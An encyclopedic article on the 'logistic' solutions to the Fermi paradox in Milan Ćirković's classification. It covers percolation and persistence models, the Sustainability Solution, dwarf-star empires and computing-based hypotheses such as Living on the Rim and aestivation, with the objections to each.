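# Logistic Solutions to the Fermi Paradox in Milan Ćirković's Classification

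## What Ćirković means by a logistic solution

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the age and size of the Galaxy, which seem to allow many old civilizations, and the absence of any sign of them. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian pioneer of spaceflight, had published a similar argument in 1933, and Michael Hart and Frank Tipler developed it in detail from 1975. Scientists, philosophers and novelists have since proposed dozens of answers.

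Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, sorts 36 answers to the Fermi paradox into four classes in his book *The Great Silence* (2018). He calls the fourth class "logistic". In a logistic solution, other civilizations may well exist, but general physical, economic or biological limits keep them from spreading to us or keep us from noticing them. The term is closer to logistics in the sense of supply and transport, and is unrelated to the logistic curve in mathematics.

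### The paradox in its strong form

Fermi's argument, as Ćirković (2020) recounts it in *Velika tišina*, the Serbian edition of the book, compares the time needed to cross the Galaxy with the Galaxy's age. The Galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so a ship moving at one percent of the speed of light would cross it in some 10 million years, and the Galaxy is roughly a thousand times older than that. In *Fermi's Paradox*, a review article that preceded the book, Ćirković (2009) estimates that one civilization could settle the whole Galaxy in 10^6 to 10^8 years, which he calls the Fermi–Hart timescale.

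These settlement times are a problem because most Earth-like planets are older than Earth. In Fermi's day one could still believe that Earth was among the oldest and that other civilizations would be behind ours. In 2001 the astronomer Charles Lineweaver calculated that Earth-like planets began to form more than 9 billion years ago, and Ćirković's 2009 review uses a median age of 6.4 ± 0.7 billion years for them. Earth is about 4.46 billion years old, so the typical Earth-like planet has a head start of 1.9 ± 0.7 billion years, which is 19 times the longest settlement time and 1,900 times the shortest.

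In the book, Ćirković revises the 2009 figure slightly, to 1.7 ± 0.7 billion years, and adds in a footnote that later, more precise studies found a larger gap. His argument works with any of these values, because even one billion years, the low end of the revised estimate, is ten times as long as the slowest settlement he considers.

The shortest estimates of settlement time are based on self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material at their destination and send the copies on, so that their number grows exponentially. Such probes make the paradox worse, but Ćirković stresses that it exists without them too. He also relies throughout on the Kardashev types, which rank civilizations by whether they use the energy of a planet (Type I), a star (Type II) or a galaxy (Type III).

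How hard the problem is depends on what exactly is missing. Reader reviews of *The Great Silence* on Goodreads reproduce three versions from the book. The mildest concerns the absence of extraterrestrials on Earth, and a weak version extends this to the whole Solar System. The strong version concerns the absence of any deliberate act, side effect or trace of another civilization anywhere in our past light cone, which is all the places and times from which light could have reached us by now. Ćirković holds that this total absence is incompatible with many civilizations having the abilities we usually ascribe to them.

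Under the strong version of the paradox, explaining why nobody has come here is not enough, because the same hypothesis may not explain why we see no engineering around distant stars. Detecting a single alien signal would not resolve the paradox either, since we would still have to explain why we hadn't detected any other civilizations.

### The assumptions and the four classes

A large old Galaxy and an empty sky do not contradict each other until one adds some premises. The 2009 review names five:

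- naive realism: the world is broadly as we observe it, and that includes the lack of visitors
- naturalism: life and intelligence arise by natural processes
- Copernicanism: nothing is special about Earth, the Solar System or us as observers
- gradualism: the processes at work today are a good guide to the past and the future, without sudden breaks
- non-exclusivity: we should prefer explanations that need few independent causes

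Ćirković keeps naturalism fixed and builds his classes by giving up one of the other assumptions. Giving up realism produces the "solipsist" solutions, in which extraterrestrials are or have been around and our observations are misleading. These include the zoo hypothesis, that older civilizations deliberately leave us alone, and the idea that we live in a computer simulation. Giving up Copernicanism produces the "rare Earth" solutions, in which planets or minds like ours almost never arise. Giving up gradualism produces the "neocatastrophic" solutions, in which something sudden, such as nuclear war or gamma-ray bursts that sterilize large parts of the Galaxy, cuts civilizations short or delays them all. The list in the novelist Damien Broderick's (2019) review of *The Great Silence* has thirteen solipsist, five rare Earth and ten neocatastrophic hypotheses.

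The remaining eight solutions are logistic, and they do not reject realism, Copernicanism or gradualism. CERN Courier's review, *The Great Silence* (2018), calls the logistic class the most heterogeneous of the four and derives it from possible universal physical, economic or metabolic limits.

Ćirković writes in his preface that each of the four families of solutions comes from abandoning one postulate. According to one Goodreads reader, logistic solutions abandon a set of "economic" assumptions about what advanced civilizations can do. That fits a complaint Ćirković had already made in 2009, when he called it a non sequitur to infer from "life fills every available niche" that civilizations will colonize the stars, and regretted that most writers treat interstellar expansion as the default. Logistic solutions therefore reject the inference that if civilizations could have expanded, they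 would have, and we would see it.

Ćirković and Bradbury (2006), in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, still described the usual answers as either "rare Earth" or "neo-catastrophic". Three years later Ćirković had three classes, plus a short section headed "Other Solutions" for ideas that fitted none of them. The logistic class grew out of this section, which contained models of colonization that leave large empty bubbles, his own proposal with Bradbury that advanced civilizations move to the cold edge of the Galaxy, and an argument by Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum that fast expansion is unsustainable. These became Persistence, Living on the Rim and Sustainability, respectively, in the book. The section also mentioned a novel by Karl Schroeder, apparently a precursor of Brown Empire, with a whole Galactic ecosystem around brown dwarfs, objects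 too small to shine as stars do.

These are the eight, with the page on which each appears in the book:

| Hypothesis | Page | In one line |
|---|---|---|
| Red Empire | 210 | Civilizations drift towards dim red dwarf stars and so pass the Sun by |
| Brown Empire | 211 | They prefer brown dwarfs or planets that float free of any star |
| Persistence | 213 | Colonization leaves large gaps, and we live in one |
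| Living on the Rim | 217 | They migrate to the cold outskirts of the Galaxy, where computing is more efficient |
| Eternal Wanderers | 219 | They live on artificial worlds that travel through space and have no use for planetary systems |
| Great Old Ones | 219 | They lie dormant until a colder universe makes computing cheaper |
| Sustainability | 221 | Fast growth cannot last, so any expansion that continues is slow |
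| Galactic Stomach Ache | 223 | A life without physical stress makes them ill, and the illness absorbs their resources |

### Where the class ends

Two hypotheses outside the class show how Ćirković draws its border, and also that the border is not very firm.

Ćirković (2018) discusses Resource Exhaustion in the book's chapter on neocatastrophic solutions, though he grants that it is related to the logistic ones. On this hypothesis, expanding civilizations strip one planetary system after another, then collapse and leave behind a bubble of spent systems that slowly replenishes naturally. We happen to have evolved inside such a bubble. Ćirković classifies the hypothesis as neocatastrophic because the collapse is sudden and breaks with gradualism, but he argues that the decisive question is economic. Physics permits making any element out of any other by nuclear transmutation, so a civilization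 with enough energy never runs out of materials, and the question is whether transmutation is cheaper than bringing them in from elsewhere. The hypothesis also has a solipsist side. If someone mined the Solar System two or three billion years ago, the asteroid belt or the Moon might still hold traces, and the apparent absence of visitors would be an illusion.

Ćirković seems to classify solutions by how the process unfolds over time. He counts a steady limit on all civilizations as logistic, but not a boom followed by a crash.

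The Hermit Hypothesis, in which intelligent beings never leave their home system or become detectable from afar, is a borderline case of a different kind. Ćirković treats it as a claim about will, because he sees no physical reason, holding everywhere in the Galaxy and at all times, that would prevent travel or messaging. If the disc of the Milky Way held one marble-sized rock in every cubic kilometre, for instance, nobody could travel between the stars except very slowly, but we know that it does not. Under the hypothesis, then, every civilization must choose to stay at home and be able to impose that choice on every group and individual within it. Each must also work to stay hidden, since ordinary industry already makes a planet visible. Ćirković considers this very unlikely, and Broderick's list of 36 does not include the Hermit Hypothesis.

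Some of the solutions in the table blur the contrast between will and ability. The Eternal Wanderers could visit the Solar System but are not interested, and the Great Old Ones could act now but choose to wait. They differ from hermits because they have a reason based on something general that any civilization would face, such as the energy needed to compute at a given temperature. Most logistic solutions are better described as incentives that follow from limits than as limits themselves. This makes them more plausible than the Hermit Hypothesis but leaves them open to the same kind of criticism.

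### Two standing objections, and the grades

Ćirković himself raises that criticism. In the 2009 review he objects to nearly everything in the "Other Solutions" section on two grounds, non-exclusivity and the lack of visible engineering.

Ćirković takes non-exclusivity from the astronomer and novelist David Brin, who reviewed the field in 1983. Nuclear war could explain an empty Galaxy only if every civilization destroyed itself that way, each for its own local reasons, since nothing connects the politics of one planet with those of another. A gamma-ray burst is a better explanation in this respect because a single event affects a great many planets at once.

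This is a demanding requirement. If N civilizations arise and each independently stays home with probability p, the chance that all of them stay home is p^N. For a thousand civilizations that are each 99 percent likely to stay home, that chance is about 1 in 23,000. Raising it to even odds would require each civilization to be about 99.93 percent likely to stay home.

The objection from missing engineering starts from the strong form of the paradox. We could notice a civilization a billion years older than ours even if it never came here. It might surround its star with a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures most of the starlight and must then radiate that energy as infrared. Ćirković argues that our telescopes should be able to detect such a civilization unless it worked hard to hide its heat. Even if we live in an uncolonized bubble, we should still see signs of engineering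 outside it. This objection is strongest against hypotheses about where civilizations settle, such as Persistence, because they explain why the Solar System is empty but do little to explain why we see no engineering elsewhere. Hypotheses in which civilizations are dormant or use very little energy offer at least the beginnings of an answer.

In the book's eighth chapter, Ćirković grades the hypotheses from A to F, which Broderick finds rather subjective. Nine of the 36 get an F. None gets a plain A, and the only A-minus goes to the Gaian Window, a "rare Earth" hypothesis that few planets develop a biosphere that keeps itself stable. According to a reader on Goodreads, half of all the hypotheses get a D or F, and the only B-plus goes to Deadly Probes, a neocatastrophic scenario in which machines hunt down young civilizations. So no logistic hypothesis gets higher than a B. Galactic Stomach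 Ache gets a C, though Ćirković counts it among his personal favourites.

### Is the scheme fair?

Philosophers who reviewed the book assessed each hypothesis and concluded that all eight logistic ones fail non-exclusivity. They also argued that Red Empire and Brown Empire violate realism. If they are right, these two would be partly solipsist and the logistic class would be less uniform than it looks. More broadly, they argued that no plausible answer to the paradox can meet all of Ćirković's standards at once, so the standards need revision.

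Ćirković had already conceded in his 2009 review that nobody had yet found a clearly non-exclusive solution that satisfies every methodological requirement. If every candidate fails a test, we learn little about the logistic solutions in particular from their failing it too.

In *Milan M. Ćirković: The Great Silence*, the astronomer Jason Wright (2018) argues that the paradox is overstated. In his reading, the book assumes without justification that some ancient civilizations would by now have nearly reached the top of Kardashev's scale, and that they could hardly fill the Galaxy with technology without our noticing. Wright finds the second assumption especially odd because Ćirković makes detectability a central concept and says nobody can yet quantify it. He proposes two answers that the book omits, though he suspects many SETI researchers would favour them: near-complete Dyson spheres are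 rare for a mix of economic, engineering and physical reasons, and we have hardly begun to look.

The Dyson-sphere answer is not classed as a logistic solution, but it works like one. It posits a general limit and, unlike most of the eight solutions in the class, directly addresses the missing-engineering objection. Its omission looks like a gap in the class.

The claim that we have hardly looked is a different kind of answer, because it casts doubt on the silence without making any claim about the civilizations. It has weakened slightly since 2018. Carmona (2026), in *Cellular Cosmic Isolation*, cites a null result from early 2024 by Breakthrough Listen, a large radio search, which covered 97 nearby galaxies at frequencies from 1 to 11 gigahertz. That result is evidence against very powerful transmitters in that band, but not against civilizations that do not broadcast. Centauri Dreams'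 *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) also points out that much of the Solar System has yet to be examined for probes.

Ćirković has a decent reply to the charge of exclusivity, which is that non-exclusivity comes in degrees. His 2009 wording already allows for this. He says we should prefer non-exclusive solutions "as long as we have any choice", and that the migration to the Galactic rim violates the principle only "modestly", depending on how many advanced societies care above all about using resources efficiently. Physics is the same for everyone, so a physical limit works as one shared cause. Only the response to it has to be uniform, which is a much smaller coincidence than a thousand unrelated nuclear wars.

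Several limits can also act together. *Formalizing the Fermi paradox and combining consistent explanatory hypotheses* (Costa-Leite, 2022) considers combining hypotheses that do not contradict one another, and Ćirković also sees room for such synergy. How much this helps depends heavily on the number of civilizations. If the Galaxy has had only ten in its history, a single limit with a 99 percent chance of stopping each one leaves about a 90 percent chance that none expands. If it has had a million, two independent limits of that strength still let about a hundred through, and on the Fermi–Hart timescale one is enough to settle the Galaxy within 100 million years.

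## Hypotheses that limit where and how fast civilizations settle

Six of the eight logistic solutions concern where civilizations settle or how fast they spread. Persistence and Sustainability have models that can be checked, and most of the literature is about these two. Of the other four, three rest only on a preference attributed to civilizations, and one rests only on an illness.

### Persistence and the percolation model

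Geoffrey Landis presented the idea behind Persistence, that settlement leaves large gaps, at a NASA symposium in 1993 and published it five years later. Landis (1998), in *The Fermi Paradox: An Approach Based on Percolation Theory*, treats settlement like a liquid seeping through a porous material, which is the classic subject of percolation theory. The model has three assumptions:

- Ships have a maximum range, so each colony can reach only a small number N of suitable stars.
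- Messages between stars take years, so each colony soon develops a culture of its own.
- With probability P, that culture founds colonies on every free star within reach. Otherwise it founds none, and it never changes its mind.

Landis guessed that P was 1/3 and put N at about 5. According to *Quantifying the Fermi paradox in the local Solar neighborhood* (Cartin 2018), Landis based N on the five single, roughly Sun-like stars that a star catalogue listed within 30 light years.

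Whether settlement dies out depends on how many new founding colonies each founding colony produces. With N = 5, one neighbour is the star the settlers came from, which leaves four to settle. If P = 0.2, a founding colony produces on average 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 new founding colonies. Each generation is therefore smaller on average than the last, and the expansion stops after an average of 25 colonies. If P = 1/3, the average rises to 1.33 and the number of colonies can grow without end, but the expansion still dies out by chance in about 35 percent of cases. The threshold is P = 1/4, where each founding colony produces one new founding colony on average.

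This calculation ignores competition between neighbouring colonies for the same stars, which makes spreading harder. On a cubic lattice, where every star has six neighbours, the simple calculation gives a threshold of 1/5, but the true value is about 0.312. Landis ran his example on such a lattice, so his P of 1/3 was barely above the threshold.

That choice matters because the size of the gaps depends on how close P is to the threshold. Well below it, settlements form islands in an empty Galaxy. Near it, both settled and empty regions can be arbitrarily large. Far above it, the only gaps are small pockets, each surrounded by colonies that have stopped expanding. On the cubic lattice, settlers are certain to miss a star if all six of its neighbours are stay-at-home colonies. The chance of that is (1 − P)^6, which is 9 percent at P = 1/3, 1.6 percent at P = 1/2 and less than 0.01 percent at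 P = 0.8. So Persistence needs P to lie in a fairly narrow range, and nothing in the model explains why it would.

The hypothesis gets its name from statistical physics, where persistence means that some sites remain unvisited long after wandering particles have had time to reach them. Kinouchi (2001), in *Persistence solves Fermi Paradox but challenges SETI projects*, applies this to stars. The probability U that a site is still unvisited at time t can take the form

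U(t) = U∞ + C t^(−θ)

where C and θ are constants. The second term shrinks much more slowly than exponential decay would. With θ = 1/2, for example, waiting a hundred times as long reduces it only tenfold. The first term does not shrink at all, so if it is above zero, some sites stay unvisited forever.

Kinouchi compares us to an uncontacted Amazonian tribe. Aircraft have had ample time to reach every part of the Earth, yet the Brazilian government estimated at the time that there were about two hundred such groups. A tribe that inferred from its isolation that no global civilization exists would be wrong. Kinouchi also points out that a civilization like ours could only have developed independently in a place that nobody had settled. We should therefore expect to find ourselves in such a place, however rare those places are.

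Kinouchi's 2001 idea is a good answer to the worry that we would have to be unusually lucky to live in an unvisited region, but it doesn't show that such regions exist. At the time, Kinouchi had only announced simulations to test it. In *Invasion percolation solves Fermi Paradox but challenges SETI projects* (2018), Galera, Galanti and Kinouchi presented a model in which the settled region grows slowly and has a fractal shape with large voids. Both papers conclude that searching near the Sun may be a mistake, because unvisited stars cluster together.

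### Objections to the percolation model

The most damaging objection is that the gaps depend on colonies never dying and never switching between expanding and staying at home. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, kept P = 1/3 and six neighbours but relaxed these two assumptions one at a time. In one version, colonies die after 20 time steps. When a colony on the edge of a gap dies, its star becomes free and the expansionist colonies trapped behind it can get through. In the other, every colony has a 1 percent chance per time step of switching from staying at home to expanding, or back. Expansion halted in Wiley's simulation under Landis's rules, but with either change it reached every site, unless colonies died so quickly that the whole civilization disappeared first.

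*Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) adds that colonies in contact with each other would notice an unexplored region and send more ships. It also argues that if ships can travel 100 light years, hops of that length very probably connect most of the Galaxy.

Ćirković's non-exclusivity objection applies to Persistence because the parameters of settlement would have to be similar everywhere. The objection seems only partly fair, since colonies in the model make different choices and the gaps arise by chance. Wiley considers the model's small need for speculation about alien motives one of its main strengths. But a single civilization with a P of 0.8 would fill most of the gaps others left, so the hypothesis works only if no civilization is much more expansionist than Landis assumed.

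*A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) suggests that civilizations stop exploring once each new visit teaches them too little to justify the effort, since they would learn little from visiting many thousands of red dwarfs. Any civilization could reach this limit, so it might be a common cause of limited exploration, but it is a better reason to stop exploring than to stop settling.

Ćirković also objects that we should still see civilizations beyond the edge of our gap. Kinouchi answers that the Amazonian tribe can see satellites cross the night sky but takes them for something natural, and that we might be making the same mistake. If so, the gap explains only why we have no visitors, and our failure to recognise technology has to explain everything else.

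This objection is more serious if the gaps are small, and estimates of their size vary enormously. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) says that percolation models, including one by Thomas Hair and Andrew Hedman, produce gaps on the scale of a kiloparsec, or about 3,300 light years. But Cartin reports that the gaps in Hair and Hedman's model, where a star can have up to 26 neighbours, were at most 30 light years across. If we lived in the middle of a gap that size, the nearest settlers would be about 15 light years away, and there are only 52 stars within that distance. *Astrobiological Complexity with Probabilistic Cellular Automata* (2012), a simulation by Branislav Vukotić and Ćirković, produced settled clusters mostly around 330 light years in size, with very few large ones.

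### Moving stars and colonies that die

Cartin replaced the lattice with the real positions of 5,481 star systems within 40 parsecs (130 light years) of the Sun. The result depends heavily on which stars settlers will accept. If they accept only single stars at least as bright as orange K dwarfs, which are a little dimmer than the Sun, and have a range of 4.2 parsecs, they could settle a cluster of 922 such stars and never reach us. The Sun belongs to a separate group with only seven others. At a range of 4.3 parsecs, the two groups merge. Cartin suggests that the Solar System may lie in a "galactic cul-de-sac".

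Such a cul-de-sac wouldn't last long. Stars near the Sun move at around 30 kilometres per second relative to each other, and at that speed it takes only about 3,000 years to cover the missing tenth of a parsec. Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, raise this problem for almost all earlier models, which kept the stars fixed. They estimate the average wait until a usable system drifts within range as

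T = 1 / (f ρ v π d²)

where f is the fraction of systems that settlers can use, ρ the density of systems, v the typical speed of the stars and d the range of a ship. If ships can travel 10 light years and only 1 percent of systems are usable, T is about 1.4 million years. A civilization with a head start of 1.7 billion years could wait that long more than a thousand times. The paper accordingly finds that settlers can readily fill the Galaxy under conservative assumptions about their ships.

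Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues also find that systems can be empty because their colonies have died. In the simplest version, which uses two rates from Kinouchi's model, each colony founds new ones at rate p and dies at rate q. If colonies can reach all systems equally easily, the settled fraction tends towards 1 − q/p, so half the systems are empty at any time if colonies die half as fast as they reproduce. Usable worlds are also unevenly distributed by chance. Where they are plentiful, clusters of settlements survive for a long time, with large unsettled regions between the clusters. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues call the scarcity of usable worlds the Aurora effect, after a Kim Stanley Robinson novel in which a planet that looks habitable turns out to be unfit for settlers.

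Mortality closes the gaps in Wiley's simulation but keeps them open here because Wiley counts a star as reached if anybody has ever settled it, whereas Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues ask which stars have settlers now. Somebody may have settled Earth in the distant past, and geological processes may have since erased the evidence. Their hypothesis is a more plausible form of Persistence than Landis's because it doesn't require any colony to refuse expansion permanently. It still doesn't explain the missing engineering.

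Later work has not changed this picture much. In *Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (2024), even the largest simulated civilizations leave big gaps in which small ones survive. One reason is that their planets run out of colonization attempts, which has the same effect as Landis's permanent refusal. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) accepts that short-lived settlements and slow launches would leave unvisited regions. Kipping (2026) is more sceptical in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, arguing that the Aurora effect would probably be weaker for self-replicating machines because they do not need a habitable planet.

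### Sustainability

Persistence allows fast expansion with gaps. Sustainability denies that fast expansion can continue. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, start by narrowing what the silence tells us:

1. If a fast-growing civilization existed, it would be here.
2. If it were here, we would observe it.
3. We do not observe it.
4. So no fast-growing civilization exists.

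The usual version of the argument concludes that there are no civilizations at all. Haqq-Misra and Baum argue that this doesn't follow, because a slow-growing civilization might not have reached us yet, and one that collapsed might have left nothing we have noticed. They also admit that even the narrower conclusion is uncertain, since nobody can prove the third premise. A probe 1 to 10 metres in size, for example, could be in the asteroid belt undetected.

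They then use evidence from Earth to explain the absence of fast-growing civilizations. Consumption cannot keep growing faster than production without exhausting resources, and the Earth has a finite mass and receives sunlight at a constant rate. Some societies, such as Easter Island in the account they follow, seem to have depleted their resources and declined. Others, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari, are intelligent and do not grow exponentially. Humanity as a whole may be moving away from exponential growth too, since projections at the time had the population peaking at around 9 billion in about 2075. If extraterrestrials face the same constraint, each fast-growing civilization must either slow down or collapse.

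The step from a planet to the Galaxy is the weak one, because an expanding civilization keeps finding new resources. But there is a limit on exponential growth in space too, which Colin McInnes worked out in 2002. Take a civilization that fills a sphere of radius R with constant population density n, so that its population is (4/3)πR³n. If the population grows at rate r, it gains r(4/3)πR³n people per year. The new territory at the frontier can hold 4πR²n times the frontier's speed dR/dt. Setting the two equal gives

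dR/dt = rR/3

The frontier must therefore move faster as the sphere grows, and it reaches the speed of light c at a radius of R = 3c/r. At 1 percent growth a year, that is 300 light years, and a civilization that starts with a sphere the size of the Earth reaches that radius in about 8,000 years. Wiley considers a frontier speed of 5 percent of c more realistic, which lowers the limit to 15 light years, reached after 7,000 years. After that, the population keeps getting denser unless its growth slows, and McInnes expected it to collapse.

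So no civilization can sustain 1 percent growth across the Galaxy, but settling the Galaxy doesn't require it. Once the settled region is wider than the Galaxy's disc is thick, a frontier moving at speed v makes room for growth at a rate of about 2v/R, where R is the region's radius. At 5 percent of the speed of light and a radius of 50,000 light years, that is 2 parts per million per year. The limit falls as the region expands, but a civilization that kept its growth below it would still reach that radius in a million years, at the fast end of the Fermi–Hart timescale.

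Wiley replies, in essence, that a society that slows its growth can go on expanding. He adds that Earth's population seems likely to level off long before anyone leaves for another star. McInnes had himself described a civilization whose population grows exponentially at the frontier and stays stable further in. Such a civilization would fill the Galaxy in a few million years. McInnes doubted that it would keep expanding, but he based that doubt on Landis's percolation model.

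Wiley also doubts that collapse could spread between the stars. In a rough example, a system sends 50 colonists to each of its four neighbours every twenty years, which is hardly enough to overwhelm a planet. When Easter Island declined, the other Polynesian islands did not decline with it. If each settled system has a 90 percent chance of collapsing independently, the chance that a hundred of them all collapse is less than 1 in 30,000. The sustainability hypothesis therefore works only if nearly every civilization collapses before it settles other stars, which requires a separate collapse on each home planet, much as the nuclear war hypothesis does.

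The other possibility is that civilizations survive but expand too slowly to have reached us. They would have to be very slow, because crossing the Galaxy's 100,000 light years in 1.7 billion years takes an average speed of only 18 kilometres per second, which is less than the speed at which neighbouring stars drift past each other. According to the Ĝ paper, William Newman and Carl Sagan found in 1981 that settling the Galaxy could take about 10 billion years if the population did not grow. But they assumed that people leave only when their home is crowded. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues repeat the objections that starships can hardly relieve overcrowding and that most human migrations probably had other motives as well.

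In *The Grass of the Universe*, Likavčan (2025, first released in 2024) reinterprets the Sustainability Solution through ecological economics, which treats an economy as a kind of metabolism that must keep its flows of material and energy steady to survive. Likavčan infers that any lasting civilization would have a steady-state or shrinking economy, and also predicts that technology is a temporary layer that eventually merges back into the biosphere. If so, an old civilization might look much like nature, which would help explain why we see no alien engineering, a question Haqq-Misra and Baum leave mostly unanswered. But the economic argument is about the finite resources of one planet, so it does not answer Wiley's objection.

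### Dwarf stars, world-ships and illness

In the Red Empire hypothesis, civilizations prefer red dwarfs, the small dim stars that make up about three quarters of the Galaxy's total. One reason would be that red dwarfs live longer, with the smallest lasting trillions of years compared with some 10 billion for the Sun. Trips would also be shorter. In Cartin's data, settlers who accept any kind of system find six neighbours within about 3 parsecs on average, while those who want only the brighter single stars have to go out to 5. Settlers would then skip the Sun as a poor choice. But the Sun still has about 5 billion years left that a civilization could use. Red dwarfs also have drawbacks, such as flares and planets that always turn the same side to the star. The bigger problem is that red dwarfs are everywhere. Even the nearest star to the Sun, Proxima Centauri, is one, so a red empire would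 be close to us and we would have to be overlooking it. This may be why the philosophers who reviewed the book thought that the hypothesis violates realism.

Brown Empire extends the same idea to brown dwarfs and planets without a star. These would offer a large supply of raw material in places that are dark, cold and free of stellar flares, and a civilization adapted to them would have little use for sunlight or warm planets. The difficulty is energy. Cartin notes that a technologically advanced species could settle brown dwarfs but might not have enough spare resources there to go on to other systems. An empire that spreads from one brown dwarf to the next needs a power source it can carry or build, such as fusion, and could then live almost anywhere, including the outer Solar System. It would also be close to us, since the nearest known brown dwarfs are 6.5 light years away.

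Eternal Wanderers who have spent many generations on board their artificial worlds might see planets as dangerous places with inconveniently strong gravity, and pass the Solar System without stopping. But ships need fuel and spare parts. Daedalus, a 1970s design for a fusion-powered starship, needs 50,000 tons of fuel for a payload of around 450 tons, and most of that fuel is helium-3, which its designers planned to collect from Jupiter's atmosphere. Wanderers who use anything similar have a strong reason to visit systems with giant planets. Slower ships need much less fuel, but they spend longer between stops and have to recycle or replace everything that wears out. A single group that decided to settle down would also be enough to start an ordinary expansion.

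Galactic Stomach Ache is the only clearly biological hypothesis of the six. Some reviewers of the book describe it as a growing burden of medical disorders, others as the effects of a life without stress. In either version, caring for the sick uses up the resources that expansion would need. The hypothesis works only if very different biologies fail in a similar way and medicine never catches up, even over millions of years. It also does not apply to a civilization of machines.

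## Hypotheses based on the energy cost of computing

Ćirković helped devise the two remaining logistic solutions, Living on the Rim and Great Old Ones. Both assume that old civilizations are postbiological, made up mainly of intelligent machines or uploaded minds, and want to compute as much as possible with the energy they have. Computing takes more energy in warmer surroundings, so such civilizations would have a reason to move somewhere colder or to wait for the whole universe to cool.

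### Landauer's principle

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing information has a minimum cost. A memory bit that could equally well be 0 or 1 has an entropy, or disorder, of k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Resetting the bit to 0 removes this entropy from the memory. Total entropy cannot fall, so at least as much must appear somewhere else. If it leaves as heat into surroundings at temperature T, the energy needed is at least

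E = kT ln 2

The minimum energy needed to erase one bit is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at a room temperature of 300 K. At 2.7 K, the temperature of the background radiation left over from the Big Bang, it is about 2.6 × 10^-23 joules. The same amount of energy can therefore erase about 110 times as many bits at the lower temperature.

A computer can avoid erasing data at most steps by keeping its intermediate results and then running backwards to clear them, which in principle uses no energy. But it still has to erase bits to correct errors and prepare new memory, so even a very advanced civilization could not entirely avoid using the minimum energy that Landauer's principle requires for erasure.

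### Living on the Rim

In *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, Ćirković and Bradbury start from the historian Steven Dick's principle that the main force in cultural evolution is the drive to improve knowledge and intelligence. They infer that advanced civilizations will want to compute efficiently, whatever their biological origins. Starlight warms everything in the Galaxy's disc but weakens with distance from the centre, so computers can run colder, and so more efficiently, in the outskirts. Supernovae are also rarer there, and stars have used up less of the hydrogen. Civilizations would therefore migrate outward until matter became too scarce.

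The paper's figures suggest that moving from our region to the Galaxy's rim gains little. Near the Sun, starlight has an energy density of 7 × 10^-13 ergs per cubic centimetre, and the background radiation has 4 × 10^-13. The temperature of a perfectly absorbing body depends on the fourth root of the total, so such a body between the stars in our region would be at about 3.5 K. Moving it to the rim would yield at most 30 percent more computation. Most of the factor of 110 comes from leaving the heat of one's own star, which doesn't require crossing the Galaxy.

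Even the 30 percent is available only to civilizations that use little power, because a computer also heats itself. A shell the size of Neptune's orbit that used all of the Sun's output would settle at about 72 K. Moving it to the rim would change that temperature by about one part in a million. The sky's temperature matters more than the computer's own heat only if the computer uses less than a few millionths of the Sun's output.

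The fuel argument is also weak, since elements heavier than helium make up less than 2 percent of ordinary matter near the Sun. But the journey would take little energy. Accelerating a kilogram to 300 kilometres per second takes less than a ten-thousandth of the energy that fusing a kilogram of hydrogen releases, and at that speed the rim is some 20 million years away. A very frugal civilization might therefore find the move worthwhile, but it is hard to see why nearly all civilizations would.

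### City-states and empires

Ćirković (2008), in *Against the Empire*, makes a broader case for staying compact, which does not depend on the Galaxy's temperature. He contrasts an "empire-state", which keeps expanding towards Type III, with a "city-state", which stays in its home system and perhaps a few others and concentrates on using its resources well. He gives several reasons why postbiological civilizations would tend towards the city-state:

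- The drive to fill every niche and leave many offspring comes from natural selection, and machines need not share it.
- Beyond a certain size, delays and noise in communication make a civilization less efficient.
- A dying star does not force anyone to leave. Fusion turns less than 1 percent of a star's mass into energy, and the gravity of a remnant such as a black hole can supply at least ten times as much.
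- Colonization is expensive, especially if others resist it, and it could destroy native life.

In his 2009 review, Ćirković relates this model to the Sustainability Solution, since both lead to compact civilizations that expand slowly if at all.

Ćirković also argues that efficient civilizations would be nearly invisible. He compares this to light pollution, since a city is visible from afar because its street lamps waste light. The analogy holds for stray light and radio signals but not for waste heat, because a civilization that runs on a star's whole output has to radiate all of it, however efficiently it computes. Efficiency can make the waste heat colder and so harder to detect, but the only way to reduce the total is to use less energy.

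The model also works only if nearly everyone makes the same choice. In a discussion of the paper on the website Centauri Dreams, one reader objected that a single expanding civilization would take over the Galaxy and become obvious. Another argued that evolution never stops and always favours those who spread. "Always" is too strong, but selection acts on anything that copies itself with variations, including software. A few dissidents within one city-state could be enough to start an expansion.

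Ćirković suggests that city-states might restrain would-be empire builders. The city-states would need a presence across the Galaxy, but Ćirković and Bradbury had argued two years earlier that policing the Galaxy against natural disasters such as supernovae would probably never be worth the resources required.

Compact civilizations might still send out probes. Ćirković expects city-states to monitor the Galaxy with tiny probes. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) points out that a civilization could keep most of its computing at home and still send nearby stars probes and archives that need few resources. So the city-state model can explain why we see no empires, but it doesn't imply that the Solar System contains no alien probes or archives.

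### Great Old Ones

Advanced civilizations may be staying where they are and waiting for the universe to cool. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, call this the aestivation hypothesis, after animals that sleep through hot summers.

As the universe expands, its background radiation cools. In about 1.4 × 10^12 years, a hundred times the universe's present age, it will fall below 2.67 × 10^-30 K. Surroundings will not get colder than that, because the cosmic horizon of a universe whose expansion accelerates gives off radiation at that temperature. Erasing a bit will then take 10^30 times less energy than at today's 2.7 K. The Earth's mass, converted into energy, would then power about a hundred times more erasures than the mass of the entire observable universe would today.

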